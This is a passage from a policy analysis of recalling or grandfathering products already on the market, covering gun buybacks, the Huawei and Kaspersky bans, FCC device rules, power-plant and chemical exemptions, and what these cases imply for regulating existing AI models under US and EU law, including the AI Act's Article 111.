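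The ATF estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. It had no list of owners, and the devices had no serial numbers. One Texas retailer sent 60,000 to be shredded, but nobody knows how many private owners complied. Some owners sued for compensation, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021.

The ATF banned bump stocks under an old machine gun statute that did not clearly cover them. Michael Cargill, a gun shop owner in Texas, handed in two under protest and sued to get them back. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The statute defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The majority held that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition, because the trigger has to reset before every shot. Congress could still ban bump stocks, but by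 the time the ATF lost, owners who had obeyed its rule had gone without their property for five years.

### Network equipment and software

A government can often reach networked products through the companies that run or supply them. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, decided that the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened national security. Congress had set up a programme, nicknamed "Rip and Replace", to reimburse smaller mobile and broadband companies for removing and replacing the two firms' equipment. This should have been one of the easier cases, because the companies knew where their equipment was and the FCC knew which companies had it.

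The main obstacle was money. Congress first provided about $1.9 billion, about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. In December 2024 it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion more. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies. By December 2025, companies had finished 13 of the 126 projects. Six months later they had finished 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

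Delays continued even with full funding. In May 2026 the FCC gave 26 companies more time, partly because of late deliveries and slow permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). In its June report to Congress, the FCC also cited worker shortages and bad weather. Unlike a rifle owner handing in a gun, a phone company needs a working replacement before it removes a transmitter, or its customers lose service.

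The Commerce Department used a much cheaper method against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred the company from providing its software to Americans. Antivirus software recognises malicious programs partly by signatures, or patterns in their code, and its maker must constantly send out new ones. The department let Kaspersky keep sending them until September 29, 2024, so that customers could find another product. From then on, the company also had to stop running its cloud service for spotting threats on American computers, according to Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*.

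The Bureau of Industry and Security warned people who kept the software that they did so at their own risk, but did not threaten to punish them. Old copies could still run, but they became worse at catching new malware. In September 2024 Kaspersky used its own update channel to replace its software on many American customers' computers with UltraAV, an American product. Some customers were alarmed to find a program they had never chosen. The government paid no compensation and did not need to find any users, although it is unclear how many old copies are still running.

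### The FCC's power over approved devices

Companies generally need FCC approval to sell radio-emitting devices in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that national security agencies or Congress have found too risky. In November 2022 it stopped approving new models of equipment on the list but left earlier approvals in place, so companies could keep importing and selling their old models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the FCC that the old models were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones.

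In October 2025 the FCC gave itself a way to end this exemption. It can now forbid further imports and sales of an approved product. The approval itself stands, so the ban takes effect "without affecting continued operation or use", according to the FCC order. Officials must first publish their reasons and give the public at least 30 days to comment. They must consider the economic effects but give particular weight to the security finding that put the product on the list.

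The FCC first used the power on June 26, 2026, in *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). The order covers older products from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Small security firms objected, including one that said it had $28,000 of Hikvision products in stock and earned all its revenue from the brand. The FCC replied that national security outweighed lost sales and that other suppliers were available. It had warned that a long delay would encourage importers to rush in more of the equipment, and the order took effect on July 16.

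The order has large gaps. Hikvision cameras are on the list only for certain uses, such as police work and guarding government buildings, so a dealer can still import old models for a corner shop. The order also does not affect cameras that people have already bought, including those in police stations. The ban on selling Hikvision cameras to guard critical infrastructure is on hold, because a court rejected the FCC's definition of that term in 2024 and the FCC has not adopted a new one. Hikvision has also asked an appeals court to review the October 2025 rules.

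Drones have had a similar exemption. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List, which blocked new models. Already approved models from the Chinese company DJI were still legal to buy and fly in July 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). The FCC has since exempted toy drones, drones that the Pentagon has vetted, and drones that contain enough American parts, according to its *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026). The last two exemptions were due to expire at the start of 2027, but in July the FCC extended them by a year.

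The FCC has also moved to restrict some drones it had already approved. In July 2026 it proposed to stop imports and sales of certain models from nine companies, and in August it added Anzu Robotics, an American company. The FCC suspects that Anzu's drones rely on technology from a company that Congress singled out in a 2024 law. A ban on one maker's products is easy to avoid if another company can sell nearly the same drone under a new name. A further proposal, open for comment until September 2, would cover approved DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). Since the new power covers only imports and sales, people who already own these drones could keep flying them.

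### Files

DVDs came with encryption that only licensed players were supposed to unlock. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a program that removed it. Hollywood studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had put the program on its website. A federal judge in New York ordered the magazine to take DeCSS down and stop linking to other sites that offered it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The magazine obeyed, but other people had already copied the program to hundreds of websites, and some printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

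In California, the organisation that licensed the DVD encryption sued people for revealing a trade secret by posting the program DeCSS. It won an early order against them, but an appeals court reversed it in 2004. The court reasoned that so many people already had the program when the organisation asked for the order that the secret was probably lost, and with it the legal basis for restricting copies.

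The US government had similar trouble withdrawing designs for a 3D-printed gun. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down, using the same munitions rules that had once covered encryption software. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites. The government agreed in 2018 to let the company publish, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the plan. The company then sold the files to individual customers. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post gun files online if a 3D printer can use them directly, but the Liberator files are still available to anyone who looks for them.

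These orders kept the files off well-known websites and made publishers consider the legal risk. But removing most copies of a file limits access much less than removing most guns. If Tasmania really collected 90% of its banned rifles, only a tenth of them were left to use, but even if hosting companies delete 90% of the copies of a file, anyone who finds a remaining copy can make as many more as they like.

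### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares the cases on three conditions that a government might expect to help.

| Case | Did officials know who held the items? | Did the items need their supplier? | Did holders get paid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guns | In some states | No | Yes | 40–80% of banned guns recovered |
| Canadian guns | Partly | No | Yes | About 41% of the expected number recovered |
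| Bump stocks | No | No | No | Share unknown; federal ban struck down |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Yes | Partly | Yes, but less than half of costs at first | 53 of 126 projects finished by June 2026 |
| Kaspersky software | No, but the company did | Yes | No | Updates ended; many copies replaced |
| Older Hikvision and similar equipment | No | Partly | No | Some sales stopped; installed equipment stays |
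| DeCSS and gun files | No | No | No | Copies still available |

Customers' dependence on the supplier seems to have helped the Kaspersky ban most. The Commerce Department had to stop only one company, and that company already had a connection to its customers' computers. But the method suited antivirus software unusually well, because antivirus software gets worse every day it goes without updates, while a drone flies just as well a year after its last update. A government could use the same method for a hosted AI model, but not for an open-weight one.

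Compensation helps, but Canada shows that it is not enough. Australia and Canada both offered to pay for banned guns, and Australia probably recovered a larger share. The most obvious difference is timing. Australia opened its buyback five months after announcing the ban and set a firm date after which people who still had banned guns faced punishment. Canada took more than five years to open its scheme to individuals, and kept postponing the deadline. By then opponents had organised, two provinces had passed laws against the programme and a legal challenge to the ban was heading to the Supreme Court. The two countries also differ in politics and geography, so the comparison cannot show how much the delay mattered.

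Knowing who held a product helped governments less than one might expect. Tasmania, which had no register of rifles and shotguns, may have recovered a larger share of them than Victoria, which had one, though Tasmanian police could only guess at the total. The FCC knew every company in the Huawei programme, but most still missed the deadline. With a list of holders, officials know whom to pay or prosecute, but they still need the money and the replacement equipment. A count of the items is useful mainly for judging the result, as New Zealand's auditors found when they had no total to compare with the number of guns collected.

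Substitutes can help or undermine a ban, depending on whether the danger comes from the product's maker or from what the product does. The US government objected to Kaspersky because Russia might use the company to spy on Americans or sabotage their computers. Customers could switch to another company's antivirus software, which did the same job without that risk, so the government got what it wanted. Guns are dangerous because of what they do, so a criminal who switches from a banned rifle to a handgun is still armed. Most worries about AI models are also about what the product can do, whoever made it.

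## What do people do when existing products are exempt?

Taking products back is expensive and often fails, so legislators usually exempt existing products and apply new rules only to later ones. But owners may then keep exempt products longer than they otherwise would, and companies may hurry to make or sell more of them before the cutoff date. Either response can leave more of the worrying products in use than legislators expected.

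### Why legislators exempt existing products

US laws often set stricter standards for new plants and products than for old ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, attributes this to cost, fairness and politics. It usually costs a company less to fit pollution controls while building a plant than after the plant is running.

The fairness argument is that people invested under the old law and the government should not change the rules halfway through. When Congress exempted existing factories and power plants from new pollution rules in 1977, supporters also argued that a sudden change would discourage investment, according to Hsu (2006). In *Transition Policy* (2003), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow finds the fairness argument circular. He points out that laws change often and investors know it, so they have no obvious claim to a law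 that stays the same.

The political case for exempting existing products is easier to understand. Their owners can organise more easily than future buyers, who do not yet think of themselves as a group. In the 1960s, car owners in California defeated a requirement to refit their cars with emission controls. Buyers of new cars pay for such controls too, but the cost is hidden in the price of the car.

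Established companies may welcome strict rules for newcomers. If new plants must have expensive equipment that old ones don't need, fewer competitors will build plants, and the owners of old ones can charge more. Environmental groups also often support strict standards for new plants, because they represent at least symbolic progress. A bill that combines a tough standard with a generous exemption for existing plants can therefore attract support from both established companies and environmental groups.

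### How an exemption keeps old products in use

An exemption makes old products more valuable by making new ones more expensive. Stavins shows this with a model of a company that owns machines. Each machine brings in revenue *NR* a year before maintenance, and maintenance costs *C(t)* a year when the machine is *t* years old. The company scraps a machine at age *T*, when maintenance uses up all the revenue. Competition keeps revenue just high enough for a new machine to repay its price *M* over its life. Leaving out interest, this means

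∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] dt = M, with C(T) = NR.

Suppose a new machine costs $50,000 and its annual maintenance cost rises by $1,000 with each year of age. The equations then give revenue of $10,000 a year and a working life of 10 years. Now suppose a law requires a $22,000 filter on every new machine but exempts old ones. A new machine now costs $72,000, so companies will buy one only after prices have risen enough to bring in $12,000 a year. Owners of old machines get the higher price too, so they profit by keeping each machine for 12 years. The law has added two years to the life of machines without filters and given their owners an extra $2,000 a year per machine, which they will not want to lose.

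If new machines would have been cleaner even without the filter, delaying their purchase can increase total pollution for a while. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect for the stricter US emission standards that applied to new cars from 1981. The standards raised the price of new cars, and sales fell by 2% to 5% over the first five years because some drivers kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start.

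The increase was temporary. By 1990 carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% below the level expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below. Cars wear out fairly quickly, so most of the old ones left the road. Stavins expects the problem to be worse for products that last for decades, such as power plants and buildings.

### When is an exemption worth having?

Exempting an existing product can still be better than changing it. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that regulators should compare the cost of a change with the harm it would prevent beyond what existing precautions prevent.

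Suppose a factory with no controls would cause $10 million of harm over its life. An old type of scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from smoke, reduces the harm to $3 million. A new type costs $4 million and reduces it to $2 million. A company building a factory should install the new scrubber, because it prevents $8 million of harm. A company that already has the old scrubber would spend $4 million to prevent only $1 million of harm, so the regulator should exempt it. But if scientists discover that the smoke is five times as harmful as they thought, replacing the old scrubber would prevent $5 million of harm, and the exemption should end.

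This argument applies only to precautions that last, such as equipment, buildings and training. Experienced drivers aren't exempt from a new speed limit, because they can slow down as easily as anyone else. AI developers take both lasting and continuing precautions. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability could be expensive, but a provider can change how it monitors customers' requests to a hosted model at any time. By Shavell's reasoning, a regulator might exempt an existing hosted model from a new training rule but apply a new monitoring rule to it immediately.

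Kaplow, restating an argument he first made in 1986, is more concerned with what companies do before the law changes. He argues that a company that expects an exemption invests too much in products that may turn out to be harmful, just as people who expect government compensation for floods build too much on flood plains. If a product was dangerous all along and the regulator did not know, Kaplow thinks it can be right to charge the company even for harm it caused before the rule. He would not charge the company if the product became harmful only because something else changed, for example if it interfered with a technology invented after the product was sold.

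Shavell replies that Kaplow's objection holds for taxes and for strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, but not for regulatory standards. If regulators prescribe the scrubber, a company cannot install a worse one in the hope of an exemption. This is a good answer for an industry that already has standards, but a much weaker one for a new technology, because developers choose most of their own precautions before there are any rules. An AI company that expects its existing models to be exempt has less reason to spend money making them safe, unless it fears lawsuits or losing customers.

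Shavell and Kaplow disagree less about exemptions that never end. Shavell thinks they suit some buildings. Moving a house that stands too close to the road will be as expensive in fifty years as it is today, and the benefit will still be small. But the case for exempting an old power plant weakens every year, because the plant becomes more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) goes further, arguing that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

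### Old power plants in the United States

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme that in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers for sulphur dioxide. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Existing boilers did not need one unless their owners substantially modified them.

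Legislators expected the exemption to cover fewer and fewer plants over time, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

That figure does not prove that the exemption kept them open, since legislators may have underestimated how long boilers last. To separate the two explanations, the same researchers compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply. They allowed for differences in the boilers and in state pollution rules, which they had collected back to 1970. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year,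 a 60% reduction. That implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. Scrubbers are expensive to run as well as to build, so a utility that has plants with and without them can save money by running the ones without them more. The researchers estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. Their 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, so the size of the damage is much less certain than its existence.

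*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) uses a different method to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. Heutel modelled how owners decide whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt from the federal standards. In his simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 cuts power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 by 60%.

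Heutel also tested whether stricter standards for new plants could increase pollution, as they had briefly done with cars. In the model, stricter standards reduced investment in new boilers. But emissions did not rise, because the boilers that owners decided not to build were mostly coal-fired and would have been dirtier than the gas and oil boilers they still built. An earlier study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found a similar pattern in data from 1969 to 1983. Regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% but had no clear effect on emissions.

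The evidence that exemptions keep old plants running is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase pollution compared with having no new rule. Even so, the exemption did a lot of damage to the programme's purpose, because legislators had counted on owners replacing old plants and the exemption gave them a reason to postpone it.

### Old chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had a much larger exemption. Companies could keep making about 62,000 chemicals listed as existing without the review that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives new ones. The agency could still restrict an existing chemical, but it had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome way to reduce that risk.

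Restricting existing chemicals proved very hard. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Over the law's first forty years, the EPA used it to restrict only a handful of these chemicals.

Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now choose existing chemicals for review, evaluate them by set deadlines and act on any unreasonable risk it finds. It no longer has to prove that its measure is the least burdensome. In 2024, 48 years after the original law, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

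Exempting a chemical has a longer-lasting effect than exempting a boiler because a formula never wears out. A manufacturer can make the same substance for a century and has little reason to look for a safer one if the new substance must pass a review that the old one did not. It is difficult to measure how many safer chemicals companies failed to develop for this reason.

### Rushing to beat a cutoff date

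People may also buy a product early to get the exemption. US freight companies knew years in advance that trucks with engines built from 2007 would have to meet stricter emission standards, and they expected the new engines to cost more and break down more often. Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found that monthly sales jumped shortly before the standards took effect and slumped afterwards. Sales of the heaviest trucks fell by almost half between 2006 and 2007, although a weakening economy probably caused some of that drop.

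Gun makers also increased production before the federal assault weapons ban of September 1994, which exempted weapons and large magazines made before it took effect. The criminologist Christopher Koper found that manufacturers made more than twice as many of the weapons in 1994 as in an average year before then. Prices rose as the ban approached and fell afterwards, because dealers and collectors had bought so many. Americans could still legally buy the exempt guns and magazines for much of the ban's ten years.

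Landowners can also act before a restriction applies to them. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pine trees. US law can stop a landowner from cutting trees the bird uses, which gives owners a reason to cut them before it arrives. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael examined what happened on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners of plots close to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them at a younger age.

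These cases differ in how much harm the rush did. Companies would have bought most of the trucks anyway, a few months later. The extra guns added to a stock that lasts for decades. An open-weight AI model rushed out before a rule would be more like the guns, because it would remain available after the rule took effect.

A simple example shows how far a developer might go. Suppose that releasing a model before the cutoff date is worth 30 to its developer, in millions of dollars, because the model then escapes a set of expensive requirements. Each month of haste costs the developer 4, in overtime, lost quality and faults it has to fix later. Bringing the release forward by *m* months is worthwhile if

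30 − 4m > 0, or m < 7.5.

A developer that can only move a release date by whole months will therefore bring it forward by up to seven months, so every model due within seven months after the cutoff comes out before it. The developer saves the most time by skipping the slowest steps, which may include safety testing. The calculation leaves out harm to other people because the developer does not bear it.

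The government can remove the gain from rushing a release by setting the cutoff at the day it announces the rule. If it announces on March 1 that the rule will cover every model released after that day, a model planned for June cannot qualify for the exemption, however quickly the developer works. The government can also reduce the gain by ending the exemption early. If the exemption would save the developer 1 a month for 30 months, ending it after ten months cuts the total saving from 30 to 10, and it is then worthwhile to bring the release forward by two months at most. The table shows the developer's profit or loss in each case.

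| Months brought forward | Cost of haste | Future cutoff, lasting exemption | Future cutoff, ten-month exemption | Cutoff at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +26 | +6 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | +22 | +2 | −8 |
| 3 | 12 | +18 | −2 | −12 |
| 7 | 28 | +2 | −18 | −28 |
| 8 | 32 | −2 | −22 | −32 |

A cutoff at the announcement date fully prevents rushed releases only if the announcement is a surprise. Legislation rarely is, because drafts circulate and committees hold hearings. Suppose the developer sees a one-in-three chance that the government will announce such a cutoff during the last two months before the planned release. Releasing two months early costs 8 and is worth 10 on average, so the developer still hurries, but the uncertainty reduces the rush from seven months to two.

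### What governments have tried

#### Cutoffs set in the past

Some governments already use early cutoff dates. In Massachusetts, a new zoning rule does not apply to buildings that existed, or had a permit, before officials first published notice of the public hearing on the rule. If a developer reads the notice and then hurries to get a permit, the rule still applies to the building.

The US sulphur dioxide trading programme of 1990 gave existing power plants free permits to pollute based on how much fuel they had burned from 1985 to 1987, so a company could not get more permits by burning extra coal while Congress debated the bill. Owners also kept their permits after they closed a plant, as Bialek and colleagues note, so the permits gave them no reason to keep it open.

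Setting a cutoff date in the past has drawbacks. Companies that see a government do this will expect it to happen again, and may start building up their claims well before the next law. While a bill is pending, businesses also don't know whether it will pass or what it will finally require. A company that delays a harmless product to comply with a bill that later fails loses money unnecessarily.

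#### Exemptions that expire

An end date for the exemption limits how long old products can stay in use and makes it less profitable to rush products out before the law applies. Including an end date in the original law is much easier than adding one later. In 1998 Senator Leahy introduced a bill that would have made old power plants meet the New Source Review standards within ten years, and Senator Lieberman introduced a similar one. Congress passed neither, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*. By then the plants' owners had benefited from the exemption for two decades and had a strong incentive to keep it.

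The European Union had more success with chemicals. Its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, ended an exemption for chemicals already on the market. Companies had to register these chemicals and supply safety data by 2010 for those made in the largest quantities and by 2018 for most of the rest. Companies that missed the deadline could no longer legally sell the chemical. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals, although regulators later found gaps in much of the safety data.

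An end date affects behaviour only if people believe in it, and Canada weakened that belief by repeatedly extending its gun amnesty.

#### Losing the exemption after a change

Many zoning rules end a building's exemption if the owner spends more than a certain share of its value, often 50%, on altering it. Shavell considers this reasonable because it is much cheaper to bring wiring up to standard when builders have already opened the walls. The share spent is only a rough guide to the cost of upgrading, but officials can check it easily.

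New Source Review had a similar provision, and it caused decades of argument. An exempt plant had to meet the standards for new plants if its owner made a "major modification" that increased emissions, but not if the owner did routine maintenance. Nobody could say exactly where the line between the two was. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and a federal power agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority, over work done up to twenty years earlier, seeking penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that they had only replaced worn parts.

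The provision could discourage improvements as well as life extensions. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would use less fuel. A regional EPA official decided this was a major modification. The company agreed not to run the plant harder than before to avoid fitting new pollution controls.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, tested how common this was. They compared coal plants that already had scrubbers, for which losing the exemption would matter little, with plants that did not. In their preferred estimate, plants without scrubbers spent 6.1% less on capital during the period of strict enforcement from 1998 to 2002. The industry had warned that these plants would become less fuel-efficient, but they did not. The published version, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), *Enforcement of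 vintage differentiated regulations*, also found less investment, and found no discernible effect on emissions.

In 2003 the EPA tried to end the dispute by treating any equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the plant unit. A court struck that rule down in 2006. Shavell objects that spending is the wrong test for power plants. He would ask whether the work gives the owner a cheap opportunity to install better pollution controls, even if the work itself does not increase pollution. That is harder to judge, but a single plant pollutes enough to justify the effort.

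AI regulators would face the same problem with updates. If any change ended a model's exemption, a provider might hesitate to fix a security flaw. If no change did, the provider could gradually turn an exempt model into a new one. A regulator could let providers add safeguards freely and end the exemption only when an update makes the model substantially more capable, but it would need a reliable way to test for that.

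#### Phase-outs and rules for everyone

Governments can also exempt no one and give all companies time to adjust. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The limits applied to established manufacturers as well as new ones, and governments tightened them in steps as the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved. Industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

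The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep the refrigerators they already had. This avoided the cost of a recall but kept up demand for CFCs to refill old equipment, and smugglers met some of that demand in the 1990s. The phase-out worked well because a small number of companies made the chemicals, and several of them could also sell the substitutes. A similar phase-out could work for hosted AI models, which a few companies control, but it would do little to restrict open-weight models after their release.

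A tax or a trading system can treat old and new products equally. From 1995 or 2000, large power plants of any age needed a permit under the sulphur dioxide programme for each ton they emitted, so old, dirty plants became more expensive to run. Governments can also pay people to give up old products. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have reduced emissions more than the new-car standards alone.

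If the government is going to help owners anyway, Kaplow prefers compensating them to exempting them, because an exempt manufacturer can keep making a dangerous product that a ban with compensation would stop. He thinks delaying the whole rule is worse still, because newcomers can then make the product too, and may rush to do so before the delay ends. His ranking assumes that the government can afford the payments, but in the case of Huawei's network equipment it often could not pay promptly.

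### Would AI developers behave the same way?

No published study seems to have tested whether AI companies have rushed releases to beat a legal cutoff. The timing of GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI did not try to. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, five days after the European Union's first rules for general-purpose models took effect. Models already on the market when the rules took effect had two more years to comply. GPT-5 would have qualified if OpenAI had released it a week earlier, so the company probably thought the exemption was worth little compared with the risk of launching an unfinished product.

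One case cannot show how companies would respond to a stricter rule. The EU's requirements were mostly about documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, managing risks. A rule that could stop a release would give developers a much stronger reason to release models before it took effect. A rush is also hard to detect because AI companies already try to release models before their rivals do. A researcher would need to compare actual release dates with planned ones, which companies rarely publish.

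AI models also go out of date far faster than power plants. Companies replace their leading models within months, which limits how long an exemption is useful. If a provider will withdraw a model after eight months and the exemption saves 1 a month, as in the earlier example, the exemption is worth 8, which is hardly enough to justify rushing the model's release by two months. Hosting an old model also takes up computers that the provider could use for a better one. Exempt hosted models may therefore disappear without any action by the regulator, as Senator Baker expected old power plants to do.

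That could change if the rules for new models became very expensive to follow. A provider might then keep and improve an exempt model for years, as utilities did with their boilers. Whether this would be dangerous depends on the model. New power plants were usually cleaner than old ones, but new AI models are usually more capable, so an old model may do less damage if misused than its replacement would, even if its safeguards are weaker.

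Open-weight models are more like exempt chemicals. A file does not wear out, and storing it costs almost nothing. In Stavins's model, owners scrap a machine when it costs more to maintain than it brings in, but a copy of an AI model's weights never reaches that point. Most users will still move to something better when it appears, except those who want the old model for something that newer models refuse to do. A law that restricts new models and exempts old ones gives those users more reason to keep their copies.

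## How does the law treat AI systems already on the market?

US and EU law make it hard for a government to punish a company for selling something that was legal at the time, but fairly easy to stop further sales. Lawmakers who exempt existing AI systems are therefore usually making a policy choice rather than meeting a legal requirement. The EU has exempted many existing systems with no end date, while China's rules contain no such exemption.

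### How far back can a law reach?

Suppose a company releases a model in March and Congress bans it in September. US courts treat a law that punishes the company for offering the model over the summer very differently from one that punishes it only if it still offers the model in October.

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from making an act a crime retroactively. This does not protect a person who keeps doing the act once it is illegal. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had lawfully bought liquor for his own use before the state banned possessing it. The Supreme Court held that the state could seize the liquor because the law applied to keeping it after the ban, not to the original purchase.

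Congress has more freedom with civil laws, such as those that impose damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman who had suffered sexual harassment at work sought damages under a law that Congress passed while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court ruled against her, holding that courts should presume that a new statute does not increase liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. But the Court added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets plans made under the old one, as when a new zoning rule disappoints someone who has already bought the land.

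A company could also argue that a ban takes its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay. Owners of bump stocks tried this argument and lost. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government could ban traders from selling artefacts made with eagle feathers without compensating them, even though the feathers had been collected before federal law protected the birds. This was partly because the traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. A provider that has to stop selling access to a hosted model is in a similar position, since it keeps the weights. It would have a stronger claim if officials took the weights, because in 2015 the Court required compensation when the government demanded part of a farmer's raisin crop.

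Congress also cannot pass a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. Kaspersky made this argument against a 2017 law that barred federal agencies from using its software. An appeals court rejected it in 2018 because Congress was trying to prevent future spying rather than punish the company for anything it had done.

EU courts make a similar distinction. The Court of Justice allows a law to apply to past events only exceptionally, when the law's purpose requires it and people's legitimate expectations are respected. But new rules can normally apply at once to the future effects of an existing situation. Companies cannot expect the law to stay the same, especially if a careful business could have foreseen the change. The EU published its AI Act in 2024, so a company that releases a hiring tool in 2027 can hardly argue that the Act's rules were unforeseeable.

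Courts are more willing to accept bans on future use than rules about past conduct, because the product's owner can still obey a ban. For example, a company can stop offering a released model next month, but it can no longer test that model before release.

### Which existing systems does the EU exempt?

Article 111 of the AI Act governs products that were on the market before the rules applied to them. Its most generous exemption is for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to choose job applicants, score credit and control borders, as well as some safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers of new high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and have each system assessed before sale.

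The original Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. The EU then decided to postpone the high-risk rules because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

In the spring of 2026, lawyers disagreed over whether the exemption's cutoff date would move with the compliance deadlines. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* argued that it would not, because the negotiators had not discussed the exemption and the Commission's draft guidelines still gave the old date. On that reading, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have to comply that December. HumanXAI (2026) argued instead that anything on the market before the new deadlines would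 be exempt.

The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the cutoff. It exempts systems on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter that contains the high-risk rules. The markup in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this phrase replacing "2 August 2026". The wording is slightly imprecise, because one part of Chapter III, on the public bodies that oversee assessments, has applied since August 2025. But the duties of companies that make and use high-risk systems are in the parts that start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, so those dates are the only cutoffs that make sense.

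The change gives providers of hiring tools 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market, and gives makers of regulated products two more years. It also closes a gap in the original Act, which set the cutoff for regulated products a year before the rules for them were due to apply.

The exemption applies to a whole product line. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a company could sell a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2029. US regulators had a similar exemption for old Huawei and Hikvision models until they decided it was too generous.

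Other existing products get only extra time, as the table shows.

| Product | On the market before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | August 2, 2028 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 |
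| Part of a large EU database, such as those for visas and asylum | August 2, 2027 | Comply by December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose model | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark its output by December 2, 2026 |

### When is an old system a new one?

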